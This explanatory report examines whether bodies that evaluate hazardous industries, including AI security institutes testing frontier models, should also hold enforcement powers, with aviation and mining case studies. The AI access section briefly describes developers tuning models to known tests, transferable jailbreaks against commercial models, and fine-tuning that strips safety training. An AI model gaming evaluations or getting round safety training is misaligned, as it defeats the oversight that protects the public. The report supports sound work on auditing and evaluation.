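# Separating Evaluation Bodies' Access Rights from Enforcement Powers

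## Access, enforcement and the reasons for keeping them apart

Public bodies that oversee hazardous industries need to find out what is happening inside firms and be able to make firms change it. Often a single agency does both. In some fields, lawmakers have given the first job to an evaluation body, which is a public body that tests, investigates or studies and reports what it finds, but cannot order changes or punish. Examples include aviation accident investigators and national statistical offices. Since 2023, governments have also set up institutes to test frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time, and several of these institutes are evaluation bodies.

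An evaluation body that relies on voluntary access may be refused. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models by agreement with their developers. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models before release. In September 2026, the US government asked two leading developers to withhold new models from AISI until American authorities had reviewed them, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Firms will give access to a body that can punish them, but an engineer who knows of a flaw has a reason to keep quiet when the person asking could fine her employer.

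Giving the evaluator a power may solve one problem while making the other worse, depending on which power it is. The word "power" covers at least four things.

### Four powers

| Power | What it allows | What sets it off |
|---|---|---|
| Access right | Entering premises, obtaining records, questioning people or testing a system | The body's decision to look |
| Court compulsion | Asking a judge to order the firm to comply | A refusal |
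| Refusal penalty | A sanction for denying access | A refusal, whatever an examination would have found |
| Enforcement power | Ordering a change, stopping an activity or imposing a penalty | A broken safety rule |

Access rights, court orders and refusal penalties all concern whether the evaluation body can inspect the firm. Only an enforcement power requires someone to decide that the firm did something unsafe.

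Suppose an AI institute has a statutory right to test a model before release, and a developer refuses. The institute gets a court order, and the developer complies after running up daily fines. The institute then finds that the model gives effective help with cyberattacks. It can publish the result and tell ministers or a regulator, but it cannot delay the release. The institute has an access right, the help of a court and a refusal penalty, but no enforcement power. Lawmakers could even leave out the refusal penalty, since the court can punish a firm that defies its order.

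Access rights and enforcement powers sometimes overlap. If a statute forbids release until the institute has finished testing, a slow institute can block a product without finding fault with it. Publicity is also a kind of penalty, and it needs no statute. In 2024, as Wired-Gov recorded, a House of Commons committee called on the next government to name any developer that had refused access before release and to report the developer's justification.

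Where no access right exists, the developer decides who gets access and to what. Kembery and Reed (2024), in *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, described such decisions as often "ad hoc, opaque". They wanted companies to publish procedures and commit in advance to when they would grant or revoke each kind of access for each group of users, including governments and AI safety institutes. An institute would then at least know what to expect, but the company could still change its policy, and the institute would have no legal claim if it did.

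### Why keep enforcement elsewhere

The main argument for separation is that it encourages candour. An evaluator with an access right can demand the documents it knows about, but much of what it would like to learn is not on any list, such as an internal test that somebody quietly dropped, a near miss, or the doubts of the person who built the safety filter. Firms sometimes have reasons to share such things. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) list greater credibility and better insight into faults among the benefits to developers of deep outside scrutiny. The firm has to weigh those benefits against the chance of a penalty.

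Let *B* be a firm's benefit from volunteering a piece of damaging information, *F* the penalty if an enforcer acts on it, and *q* the chance that the information reaches an enforcer. The firm volunteers the information if *B* > *qF*, which means *q* must be below *B*/*F*. In this report's example, which uses invented numbers, *B* = 2 and *F* = 50, so the threshold is 0.04. At *q* = 0.2 the expected penalty is 10 and the firm stays silent, while at *q* = 0.02 the expected penalty is 1 and the firm speaks. A firewall, the set of rules on use, disclosure, staff and records that keeps an evaluation body's information from enforcers, works by lowering *q* below the threshold.

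A leakier firewall can leave the enforcer with less volunteered information. At *q* = 0.2 the enforcer would hear of one disclosure in five, but the firm discloses nothing. At *q* = 0.02 the firm does disclose, and the enforcer hears of one disclosure in fifty.

The inequality leaves out the chance that the regulator would have found the flaw anyway. Only the *added* chance of discovery should count. If the regulator had a 0.17 chance of learning about the flaw whatever the firm did, a disclosure that brings the total to 0.2 adds just 0.03, so the expected cost falls to 1.5 and the firm discloses the flaw after all. A regulator with good sources of its own therefore lowers the expected cost of being honest with the evaluator. Real firms do not know their *q*, though, and one well-publicised leak could raise every firm's estimate of it.

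The penalty for refusing access affects whether a firm lets the evaluator in, but it does not enter this calculation. Once the evaluator has collected what it asked for, the firm has no more reason than before to reveal an unlisted problem. Lawmakers could add a penalty for concealment, which would enter the calculation, but someone would first have to discover the concealment.

Candour also matters less when an institute can run its own tests on a model, because it then learns something about what the model does whether or not the developer wants to disclose it. Candour still matters somewhat. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer who knows the tests can adjust the model's answers on those cases without fixing the underlying flaw. The institute also has to trust that the version it received is the one the public will get. Even so, the candour argument seems weaker for model testing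 than for an air accident inquiry that depends on what a pilot is willing to admit.

Enforcement powers can also compromise an evaluation body's scientific impartiality. When a result can lead directly to a fine, the firm's lawyers will attack the method, and the body has a reason to prefer tests with a clear pass or fail over exploratory ones that might teach it more. It also acquires a stake in its past decisions, and after blocking a product it will find it awkward to publish a later result showing that the product was harmless. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes false negatives, where evaluators miss a dangerous capability, from false positives, where they overstate one. An enforcer that expects blame for one kind of error will be tempted to commit the other. The British government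 has so far described AISI's work in scientific terms. When a peer asked in October 2025 whether the institute would receive binding regulatory functions, the minister spoke of a commitment to "rigorous, scientific research" (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025).

Sometimes the regulator is partly at fault, for example because it approved the design, waived a test or ignored a warning. An evaluator inside the regulator would then have to report on its own colleagues and chief executive. An evaluator outside the regulator can say that the rule was bad or that nobody enforced it.

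### What separation costs

The obvious drawback of separating access from enforcement is that the evaluator has less leverage. A developer weeks away from a launch will assign its best engineers to the body that can stop the launch, and may give the evaluator a junior liaison and slow replies. A legal right of access guarantees the evaluator a minimum of cooperation, but it is hard to draft a statute that makes developers helpful.

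Separation also duplicates work, which is expensive in AI. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee names access to talent as one of the two things that have made AISI's work possible, and a separate regulator would need some of the same people. Duplication also adds work for developers. Charnock and colleagues note that the safeguards around outside evaluation take staff time, and that companies may lack people with experience of running them. A strict firewall makes this worse because a regulator that may not use the institute's results has to run the tests again, with a second team handling the same secrets.

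A more serious problem is that nobody may act on a dangerous finding. Voluntary cooperation, in the committee's words, does not guarantee "action when public and company safety assessments differ". According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, evidence to the committee showed that companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them. AISI could report a hazard to a developer, and the developer could still release the system.

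This is a strong objection to having an evaluator without an enforcer, but a weaker one to separating the two, because separation requires both to exist. The UK has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety, so AISI has no enforcer to be separate from. The committee's proposed remedy keeps the roles apart, with ministers deciding which risks society should accept, AISI supplying the technical evidence, and a new regulator enforcing the requirements.

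Separate evaluation and enforcement bodies still need a referral rule, which sets out when the evaluator may or must pass information to a regulator or the police. A broad rule raises *q* and reduces candour, but a narrow one can keep a finding that ought to stop a release from reaching the regulator. The trade-off is smallest for results of the institute's own tests, because nobody volunteered them and a firewall around them does little to protect candour.

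### What access to an AI model can mean

A right of access to an AI model could mean anything from use of a chat window to a copy of the whole system. The core of a model is its weights, the numbers that a developer adjusts during training. When somebody sends a query, the computer combines it with the weights to produce intermediate values called activations, then uses these to calculate a score for each possible next piece of text.

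Researchers describe an evaluator's access to a system with three terms borrowed from software testing. With black-box access, the evaluator sends queries and reads the outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals, such as some activations or the probabilities assigned to each word. White-box access covers the full system, including the weights and the gradients, which show how a small change in one part of the calculation would alter the result.

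Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access, which only lets auditors query a model, was not enough, though most voluntary outside audits of the leading models had relied on it. Auditors can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so queries can prove that a fault exists but not that it is absent. Their example is sycophancy, a model's habit of pandering to the user. An auditor limited to queries can only collect conversations in which the model did or did not pander to, say, a conservative. An auditor with access to the internals can check whether the activations encode that the user is conservative. If they do not, that is much better evidence that the model will not adjust its answers to suit the user. Gradients also let the auditor calculate which input is likely to break the model instead of guessing.

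Even those who argue for deeper access acknowledge some points against it. Some query-only attacks on language models compete well with white-box ones, and researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by developing them on an open model and then transferring them. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the necessary minimum and identifies three advantages: the auditor sees how the system would behave in practice, the method does not depend on the system's internal workings, and the risk is lower than with deeper access. When deeper access is worth having remains an open question.

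Charnock and colleagues have since proposed three levels of access. Black-box access with minimal information might be enough for a minor update or a model that poses little systemic risk. Grey-box access with substantial information would suit a significant jump in capability. White-box access with comprehensive information might suit a step-change in capability or a release decision that depends on the evaluation. They also cite newer experiments in which attacks on a model's internals brought out capabilities that queries had missed.

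The version of the model an evaluator receives matters as well as how deeply the evaluator can inspect it. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests and put filters around them, so a refusal may hide an ability. A "helpful-only" version, without the training to refuse, lets the evaluator see that ability. Charnock and colleagues class access to this version as black-box, because the evaluator still only asks the model questions. Yet it is among the more sensitive things a developer can share, because a malicious evaluator could use it in a real attack. Fine-tuning, which means training the model further on chosen examples, can serve a similar purpose, since a small number of harmful examples can undo much of a model's safety training.

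Access to documents and staff is a separate kind of access, which no depth of access to the model can replace. Casper and colleagues call it "outside-the-box" access and include training data, source code and the findings of internal tests. A developer may share full internal reports and transcripts, or only a yes-or-no statement. The evaluation organisation METR, for example, received a statement from OpenAI that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own. Staff can save an evaluator a great deal of time by sharing fine-tuning settings that may have taken the developer weeks or months to find. Candour matters most for this kind of access, because an evaluator can rerun a test but cannot easily tell that a report is missing.

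Evaluators may also have too little time. Charnock and colleagues report that AISI and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. With three weeks or less, evaluators can usually find only the obvious problems, because they cannot build new tests or repeat failed ones. A drawback of a longer window is that the developer may keep changing the model while the evaluators work.

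Developers' reluctance to grant access partly reflects a real security risk. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) cites a 2023 case in which Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers and the full weights ended up on a public file-sharing network. Google supported the study, which covers private evaluators rather than government ones. One way to reduce the risk is an interface, described by Casper and colleagues, that lets auditors run almost any white-box method while the weights stay on the developer's servers. In their comparison, it rules out only copying the weights. The interface still needs research, because some combinations of outputs would allow an auditor to reconstruct the weights. Auditors could also work in a secure room at the developer's site, much as nuclear inspectors visit the plants they check.

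The terminology of access is unsettled, which creates a risk for anyone drafting an access right. Hurel and colleagues found no agreed meaning of "sufficient access", and authors use the standard labels differently. Casper and colleagues reserve fine-tuning for white-box access or its close equivalent, whereas Charnock and colleagues allow it at the grey-box level. Charnock and colleagues also count viewing the model's raw written reasoning as black-box access, while Hurel and colleagues place it one level deeper. If a statute promised only "access", a developer could offer a query interface for five days and claim to have complied.

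## Aviation: the accident investigator and the confidential reporting system

Three US agencies share the work of keeping aviation safe. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), part of the Department of Transportation, certifies aircraft, licenses pilots and punishes people who break its rules. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) works out why aircraft crash. NASA collects confidential reports of mistakes and hazards, most of which did not end in a crash. Neither the NTSB nor NASA can ground an aircraft. The NTSB has legal powers to demand information, while NASA depends on volunteers and on a promise from the FAA not to use their reports against them.

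### Why the Board left the department

The Board began work in 1967 inside the new Department of Transportation, which also housed the FAA. Accident investigations often implicate the regulator, as happened with the DC-10 airliner. In June 1972 a cargo door burst open on an American Airlines DC-10 over Ontario, and the crew managed to land. The Board recommended that the FAA require a safer lock, but the FAA let the manufacturer make changes voluntarily. In March 1974 the cargo door of another DC-10 failed near Paris, and the crash killed all 346 people on board.

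The Independent Safety Board Act of 1974, which became law in January 1975, took the Board out of the department. Congress reasoned that the Board would have to criticise the department and its agencies, and could not do so properly unless it was completely separate from them. The U.S. Code now describes the Board as an "independent establishment".

Congress also protected the Board's ability to communicate directly with Congress. When the Board sends the White House a budget request, a legislative proposal or prepared testimony, it must send Congress a copy at the same time. Under section 1113 of Title 49 of the U.S. Code, no official may require the Board to submit such a document for review before Congress receives it.

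The Board also hears appeals from pilots and others whose certificates the FAA has denied, suspended or revoked, and appeals against some FAA fines, under a provision in the U.S. Code's *Authority* subchapter. This duty fits awkwardly with its role as an investigator, because its members sometimes decide whether an FAA sanction stands. However, the Board cannot start such a case, so it still has no enforcement power of its own.

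### Entry, subpoenas and small fines

The Board has broad access rights after an accident. Under section 1134 of the U.S. Code, an investigator who shows credentials and a written notice may enter property where the accident occurred or the wreckage lies and "do anything necessary to conduct an investigation". During reasonable hours the investigator may also inspect any record, process, control or facility related to the investigation. The Board alone decides how to test the wreckage, who carries out the test and who may watch.

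In May 2024 Congress extended the Board's right to information beyond the crash site. The Board may now require manufacturers, their suppliers and their parent companies to hand over design specifications and performance data, so that it can run its own physics-based simulations of the accident. It may also demand whatever it needs to read a recording device. *The NTSB and the FAA Reauthorization Act* (2024), a commentary by the law firm Fox Rothschild, observed that the Board's part took up 15 of the law's 517 pages and had attracted little attention.

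The Board has a more modest power when there has been no crash. After publishing a notice, it may open a general inquiry into transport safety and order a government agency or a transport company to answer written questions. Under the U.S. Code, the answers are open to public inspection, which limits what the Board can learn from them about anything that would embarrass the respondent.

The Board can issue a subpoena, a formal demand for evidence or testimony. If someone disobeys a subpoena, an order or an inspection notice, the Board's main remedy is to sue in a federal district court. The judge can order the person to comply and punish continued refusal as contempt of court.

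Fines for refusing access probably matter less than the threat of contempt. The U.S. Code's *Penalties* section sets a daily fine for obstructing the Board's examination of an aircraft or its parts, but it does not list violations of the Board's general right to enter property and inspect records, or of its new right of access to design data. The statutory maximum is $1,000 a day, which inflation adjustments had raised to $2,058 by October 2024, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Civil penalties* rule. A company that held out for thirty days would owe at most $61,740, which most airlines would hardly notice.

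Anyone who knowingly removes, hides or withholds part of a crashed civil aircraft without authority faces up to ten years in prison under the U.S. Code.

Since 2024, section 1151 of the U.S. Code has also required the Board to notify two congressional committees immediately, with an explanation, if it or the Attorney General sues an airline pilot under the aviation enforcement provisions. The Board must then report on compliance within 15 days. Congress did not remove the power to sue, but it made suits against individual airline crew members more visible.

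### From the crash to the department's reply

If an airliner's engine breaks up shortly after take-off and the aircraft crashes, the Code of Federal Regulations (2021) requires the airline to notify the Board immediately and preserve the wreckage, recorders and records. Nobody may move the wreckage before the Board takes charge of it, except to rescue people or to protect the wreckage or the public. Within ten days the airline must file a written report, with a statement from each crew member who is well enough to write one.

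For a major accident the Board sends a "go team" under an investigator-in-charge, who names the parties to the investigation at the first meeting. A party here is an organisation that supplies technical experts, and it need not be in dispute with anybody. The FAA has a legal right to take part. The investigator-in-charge chooses the others, which might include the airline, the engine maker, the aircraft manufacturer and the pilots' union. The Board needs their help because it has about 400 employees, according to NTSB's *The Party System*, and also investigates railway, road, marine and pipeline accidents.

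Each company representative signs the NTSB's *Certification of Party Representative*. The signatory promises to withhold nothing relevant and certifies that the purpose of taking part is to help the investigation, not to prepare for a lawsuit. Lawyers and insurers may not attend, and senior executives without technical expertise are generally excluded too. An organisation that breaks the rules can lose its place in the investigation.

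The experts work in groups, each chaired by a Board investigator. The engine group might include an engineer from the engine maker, a mechanic from the airline and an FAA specialist. Each group examines the evidence together and writes shared field notes, which every member signs before leaving the scene. A member who disagrees signs anyway and records the objection next to the disputed passage. The groups usually report to a joint meeting at the end of each day.

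The duty to share extends to a company's internal work. If the engine maker reviews its own procedures because of the accident, the Code of Federal Regulations requires it to tell the Board about the review and hand over the findings. It must flag any legally privileged passages, and the Board then decides whether the investigation requires making them public. This partly solves the problem of internal reports that outsiders do not know to ask for, but it depends on the company admitting that the review exists.

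The companies can also receive information during the investigation. The engine maker may have thousands of similar engines in service, so its engineers need to know quickly about a cracked part. The rules let a party, under the Board's supervision, share facts internally with people who need them to deal with a safety problem, but the party may not discuss the evidence freely in public before the Board releases it.

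Each group's chair then writes a factual report. Members can comment on the draft, but the chair does not need their agreement. Board staff then analyse the facts without the companies. Any party may submit a proposed cause and proposed recommendations, but only the Board determines the probable cause. The regulations also exclude the FAA from that decision, which matters when a bad FAA rule is a possible cause.

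The Board regards its safety recommendations as its most important product. They may address hazards that did not cause the crash, and the Board may issue urgent ones before it finishes its investigation. When the Board sends a recommendation to the Secretary of Transportation, the Secretary has 90 days under section 1135 of the U.S. Code to say in writing whether the department will adopt all, part or none of it. The reply must include a timetable for anything the department will adopt and reasons for anything it refuses. The Board publishes the exchange. The Secretary must also report to Congress every year on refusals and unfinished work involving recommendations about airline operations, and explain each missed deadline.

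Section 1135 requires the Secretary to reply to the Board's recommendations, but it imposes no such duty on the airline or the engine maker, even if the Board sends recommendations directly to them.

The Board has long reported that recipients adopt about four in five of its recommendations. That is a high rate for advice with no legal force, but it is hard to interpret because the Board itself judges whether a response is acceptable, and recipients might have made some of the changes anyway. The rate also does not show how long adoption took. After a fuel tank exploded on TWA Flight 800 in 1996, the Board recommended that the FAA require measures to keep explosive vapour out of tanks. The FAA did not issue its final rule until 2008, but the recommendation still counted as a success.

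### What the inadmissibility rule leaves usable

People who lose relatives in a crash often sue, and a government finding about the cause would be powerful evidence. But section 1154 of the U.S. Code bars the use of any part of a Board accident report as evidence in a civil suit for damages arising from a matter in the report. NIST, the US standards agency, works under a similar rule when it investigates building failures.

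The rule covers only the "report of the Board", which the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) defines as the document containing the Board's own determinations, including the probable cause. The investigators' factual reports are separate documents, and no statute bars their use in court. According to a note by Alan Armstrong Law, an aviation law firm, the federal appeals court in Washington discussed whether the factual portions of Board reports are admissible in *Chiron v. NTSB*. A lawyer can often avoid that argument by using the engine group's report, which contains much the same facts.

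A jury could therefore learn that a blade had a crack of a certain length and that a mechanic had signed off the inspection, but it would not see the Board's conclusion that the inspection was inadequate and caused the crash. The lawyers would have to prove that with their own experts, because the regulations on testimony also stop the Board's investigators from giving opinions in court. The regulations aim partly to protect the Board's impartiality and to keep its staff working on investigations. They apply to criminal proceedings as well as damages suits.

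The inadmissibility rule applies only to civil actions for damages. It does not apply to criminal prosecutions or to FAA proceedings to suspend a licence, although other rules of evidence might stop a prosecutor from using a Board report.

Cockpit recordings get stronger protection. The Board may not publish the audio, though it releases the relevant parts of a transcript. A litigant can obtain the recording only if a judge listens to it in private and decides that a fair trial requires it, and the U.S. Code then limits its use to that case. The FAA's operating rules also bar it from using cockpit voice recordings to fine a pilot or take action against a licence. This is a true limited-use rule, which stops regulators from using information given to one public body to penalise the giver. Pilots may have secured this protection, which companies have not, because they have to work all day in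 front of the microphone.

No comparable rule covers most of what the FAA learns as a party. Its representatives sit in the working groups and see the same evidence as the other members. The Code of Federal Regulations provides for the Board and other federal agencies to exchange information about the accident promptly. It also allows the FAA to question companies directly and leaves it free to collect data for enforcement. The limits on releasing information apply to FAA staff during the investigation, but they mostly delay the use of that information. If an airline's mechanic tells the engine group that he skipped an inspection, the FAA can go to the airline, ask for the maintenance records and open its own case.

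Congress has barred the Board from disclosing safety information that someone provided voluntarily, if disclosure would discourage others from doing the same. The same rule applies to any agency that receives the information from the Board. However, the U.S. Code limits this protection to information unrelated to the Board's accident investigations, and it does not expressly forbid an enforcement agency to act on what it has read.

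The NTSB therefore has only a weak firewall against the FAA. In the earlier inequality, *q*, the chance that information reaches an enforcer, is close to 1 for anything a company tells a group with an FAA member. Companies cooperate anyway, for reasons that have little to do with confidentiality. The Board already has the wreckage and the recorders, so an admission often adds little to the chance of discovery. A company that takes part also hears the facts early, can correct technical mistakes and can argue for its own account of the cause, whereas one that loses party status has to wait for the published documents.

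### Experts with a stake in the outcome

The same benefits explain the main criticism of the party system. RAND, a research institute, studied the system at the Board's request in the late 1990s. Its report, *Safety in the Skies*, identified an inherent conflict of interest, because the companies that help to establish the facts are often defendants in the lawsuits that follow. A manufacturer's engineer can influence the result without lying, by proposing tests that are likely to point to other causes or by not mentioning an old design study that nobody has asked about. RAND wanted the Board to rely more on independent experts, such as those in universities and government laboratories, especially in complicated cases, but it did not recommend abolishing the party system.

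The NTSB has kept the system and calls it "the most effective investigatory process for major transportation accidents" in its guidance for parties. The people who designed an engine know it best, and a company that learns of a fault during the investigation can start fixing it at once. The Board also relies on the ban on lawyers, the exclusion of the parties from its analysis and its control over the factual reports. These are reasonable safeguards against a company writing the conclusion, but they do less to ensure that investigators learn the right facts.

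Rivalry between the parties helps expose faults that one of them might prefer to overlook. If the engine maker wants to blame maintenance, the airline has good reason to look for a design flaw. Rivalry helps less when the parties share an interest. The manufacturer that designed a part and the FAA that approved it may both prefer an explanation that doesn't call the approval into question.

The Board's power to demand design data should reduce its dependence on the parties, because a manufacturer can no longer expect to be the only organisation able to simulate how its aircraft behaved. The Board may also hire outside experts and use the staff and facilities of other federal agencies, so it already has the legal means to follow much of RAND's advice. However, it may not have the money to do so for every complicated accident.

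A legal right of access cannot get investigators a record that was never made, as a 2024 investigation showed. In January a panel covering an unused door opening blew off a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight. Two months later the Board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, told a Senate committee that Boeing had still not provided records of the work on the panel or the names of the 25 people on the responsible team. Boeing then supplied the names but said it had no record of the work, so the investigators needed the workers to talk. Homendy wrote to the committee that continued attention to individual names might discourage employees from coming forward, and she told her staff to protect their identities.

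In June 2024, after a Boeing executive discussed the investigation with journalists, the Board punished the company by cutting off its access to investigative information, the main benefit of being a party to the investigation. Boeing formally kept its party status.

### Confidential reports to NASA

The Board's powers are of little use when a mistake doesn't cause a crash. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Investigators learned that a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach a few weeks earlier and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

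In 1975 the FAA set up a scheme to collect reports of safety incidents and offered some protection from punishment to people who reported their own mistakes. Pilots and controllers were wary of confessing to the agency that could take away their licences. The FAA therefore asked NASA to receive the reports, since NASA had aviation expertise and no power over pilots. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976, and the FAA still pays for it.

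A pilot who strays from her assigned altitude can send NASA a form describing what happened. The form has a strip with her name and contact details. NASA's analysts read the report and may telephone her if something is unclear. They then date-stamp the strip and return it to her as proof that she filed, keeping no copy. Before the report goes into a public database, the analysts remove other details that could identify her, such as the airline's name. If the report describes an urgent hazard, NASA sends a warning, without her name, to the FAA or whoever else can fix it.

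Under section 91.25 of the federal aviation regulations, the FAA may not use a report to NASA, or information derived from it, in any enforcement action. This limited-use rule would not help the pilot if a controller had seen her on radar and told the FAA. Under a separate policy, the FAA may still record a violation in that case, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence if she filed her report within ten days, the mistake was inadvertent, it did not show that she was unfit to fly, and the FAA had not found her in violation during the previous five years.

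The scheme does not cover accidents or crimes. NASA passes reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the NTSB and the FAA, with the names still attached. Someone who reports having smuggled drugs therefore gets no protection. Excluding accidents also keeps people from using the scheme to avoid an NTSB investigation. People can usually tell in advance whether an event counts as an accident or a crime, so these exceptions deter reporting less than a vague public-interest test would.

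NASA received about 400 reports a month at first and has received more than 8,000 a month in recent years, for a total of more than two million. So many people would be unlikely to report if they feared that NASA would pass their names to the FAA. NASA says it has never breached a reporter's confidentiality. After almost fifty years, a pilot can judge *q* from experience rather than rely on NASA's promise.

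The number of reports is an imperfect measure of candour. The waiver gives a pilot a reason to file whenever she suspects that someone else noticed her mistake. Such a report may be honest and useful, but it reveals less than one about a mistake that nobody else saw. Airlines also run their own reporting programmes, and many of those reports now go to NASA, so part of the growth came from easier filing. The figures also cannot show how common a problem is, because nobody knows how many people noticed it and did not report it.

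It is also hard to say which part of the scheme persuaded people to report, because NASA's role, the removal of names, the ban on enforcement use and the waiver have operated together for most of its history. The FAA's own scheme ran for only about a year before the handover, which is too short for a good comparison. Pilots' reluctance in 1975 suggests that a promise of leniency was not enough while the enforcer held the names, but it does not show that moving the reports to NASA would have worked without the leniency.

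The evidence also comes from individuals, most of whom were reporting small and recent mistakes. A pilot can write to NASA without asking her employer. A company disclosing a serious flaw in its own fleet has to consider lawsuits, lost customers and a fall in its share price, which the FAA cannot prevent. The FAA runs a separate voluntary disclosure programme for companies and, as the enforcer, receives the reports itself. Airlines have a reason to come forward because they can generally avoid a fine if they promptly report a violation and fix it.

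## Workplaces and mines: a right to enter without a right to order

The NTSB usually starts work after an accident, whereas a mine or factory inspector may find a hazard while there is still time to remove it. Somebody then has to act on the inspector's report. From 1941 to 1952, federal inspectors had a legal right to enter American coal mines but no power of their own to make operators fix the hazards they found.

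### The Bureau of Mines

Congress created the Bureau of Mines in 1910, after a decade in which more than 2,000 coal miners died each year. According to the Mine Safety and Health Administration, which regulates American mines today, the Bureau's safety work was limited to research and investigation, and it had no authority to inspect. The Cry Wolf Project's *Mine Safety Act of 1910*, which is critical of the industry, traces this design to industry advocates who wanted a bureau to study mines and make scientific recommendations to their operators. The Act denied the Bureau's employees "any right or authority" over mine inspection, so they depended on owners to let them in.

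In 1941 Congress gave federal inspectors the right to enter coal mines, but it set no safety rules for them to apply. Forbes (1954) explained in *The Federal Coal Mine Safety Act* that the inspectors could not require operators to follow their recommendations. The Russell Sage Foundation's *Preventing Fatal Explosions in Coal Mines*, a study of the explosions of 1940, still suggested that federal entry might raise the standard of state inspection. This was a reasonable hope, since state officials would now have to explain why they had ignored a hazard that federal inspectors reported.

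### Centralia

On 25 March 1947 an explosion in the Centralia Coal Company's No. 5 mine in Illinois killed 111 men. Most of the miners had finished work and were waiting at the underground trains when the last explosive charges of the shift, lit by a few colleagues, ignited coal dust. Mine operators can reduce this danger by wetting the dust or covering it with powdered rock, which does not burn. The Bureau's final report, quoted in US Deadly Events' *1947 — Mar 25, blasting causes dust explosion, Centralia No. 5 Coal Mine*, described a dry mine where nobody had dealt with the dust at its source. The company had put rock dust on parts of the haulage roads but none within 500 feet of the faces of the working entries.

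Inspectors had reported the danger for years. The state inspector, Driscoll Scanlan, sent repeated reports to the Illinois Department of Mines and Minerals. According to Illinois Times, the department's head only forwarded them to the company, which replied that the safety measures would take too much time and money. Federal inspectors also wrote critical reports, with no more success.

The federal inspectors' legal position was unusual because the government had taken control of the coal mines during a strike in 1946. This control was largely nominal, and the company's managers still ran the mine from day to day, but the formal operator was the Coal Mines Administration, which, like the Bureau, belonged to the Department of the Interior. The mine was also supposed to follow a Federal Mine Safety Code. *Administration Of The Federal Coal-Mine Safety Act, 1952-61* (Westfield, 1962) records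 that the Bureau's director issued this code in July 1946 after consulting management and labour. According to the Mine Safety Training Repository, both the dust and the blasting methods broke the code and state law.

A federal inspector at Centralia could enter the mine, compare it with a written code and report the violations. The 1941 Act did not let him order the company to clean up the dust or send the miners home. Only the state or the officials in charge of the mine could give such an order.

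Both seem to have had the power to close the mine. Robert Medill, the head of the state department, told the Post-Dispatch a few days after the explosion that Scanlan could have closed it without consulting anyone. Scanlan said he had gone to Medill and pleaded with him to close it, but Medill said he could not remember the conversation. Medill had an obvious reason to shift the blame, but he was describing the law in public, and others could check what he said.

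On the federal side, Lawyers, Guns & Money's *This Day in Labor History* (2015) recounts that Interior Secretary Julius Krug ordered 518 mines to stay closed for inspection after the explosion. John L. Lewis, the miners' union leader, asked why the closures had not come earlier. In testimony reproduced in Past Daily's *April 3, 1947*, he told Congress that, by the Bureau director's own account, only two mines complied with the code. Lewis was in a bitter dispute with the government over strikes and wanted Krug dismissed, so his account should be read with some caution. But Krug's order shows that the department could close mines when it wanted to.

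If federal inspectors had been able to stop work at Centralia, they might well have saved the 111 men. The case is weaker evidence that every evaluation body needs an enforcement power. The state inspector apparently had one and did not use it. The federal department that employed the inspectors was also responsible for the mine and for keeping the country supplied with coal, so it had a reason to put off a shutdown. The inspectors had access and their reports reached the right people, but none of those people had to act on the reports or explain publicly why they hadn't.

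### The Bureau becomes an enforcer

After the disaster, which followed years of ignored reports, both houses of Congress held hearings. Later in 1947 Congress adopted the first federal safety standards for bituminous coal and lignite mines. According to MSHA, the law provided for inspectors to notify the operator and the state mining agency of violations, but it contained no enforcement provisions and expired after a year.

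The Federal Coal Mine Safety Act of 1952 gave the Bureau limited enforcement power. Inspectors could issue notices of violation and order miners out of a mine in imminent danger. They could also order miners out if an operator failed to correct a less serious violation, according to MSHA's *Legislative History*. MSHA's *1952* (2015) says operators faced civil penalties for defying a withdrawal order or refusing to let inspectors in. An operator who broke a safety standard could therefore avoid a fine by obeying any withdrawal order that followed, but refusing entry carried a penalty whatever the mine's condition. Surface coal mines and mines with fewer than 15 employees were exempt.

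The Bureau of Mines' *Major Coal-Mine Disasters in the United States* later credited better federal and state laws, and cooperation between management and labour, with greatly reducing the number of major catastrophes. Between July 1952 and December 1961 the Bureau investigated 480 mine fires, only one of which was major. But by then the Bureau was judging a law it enforced itself, and these figures cannot separate the effect of the new powers from that of better equipment or more careful operators.

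### A health hazard evaluation

Congress had dealt with the problem in coal mines by giving the evaluator enforcement powers. When it legislated for workplaces in general in 1970, it set up two bodies. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), in the Department of Labor, sets and enforces safety rules. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), now in the Department of Health and Human Services, does research and recommends standards, but cannot fine an employer or order a change.

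NIOSH also investigates individual workplaces through health hazard evaluations. The U.S. Code's section 669, *Research and related activities*, requires it to determine, on written request, whether a substance in a workplace is potentially toxic at the levels found there. NIOSH can inspect premises and question people under the same section that OSHA uses, so the evaluation body and the enforcer have much the same access rights.

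Suppose workers in a factory suspect a solvent of causing their breathing problems. Under eCFR's *Requests for Health Hazard Evaluations*, the employer, a union officer, or an employee with written authorisation from at least two colleagues can ask NIOSH for an evaluation. In a workplace with three or fewer employees, one of them can ask alone. The workers can tell NIOSH to withhold their names from the employer, who then receives a summary of the request instead of a copy.

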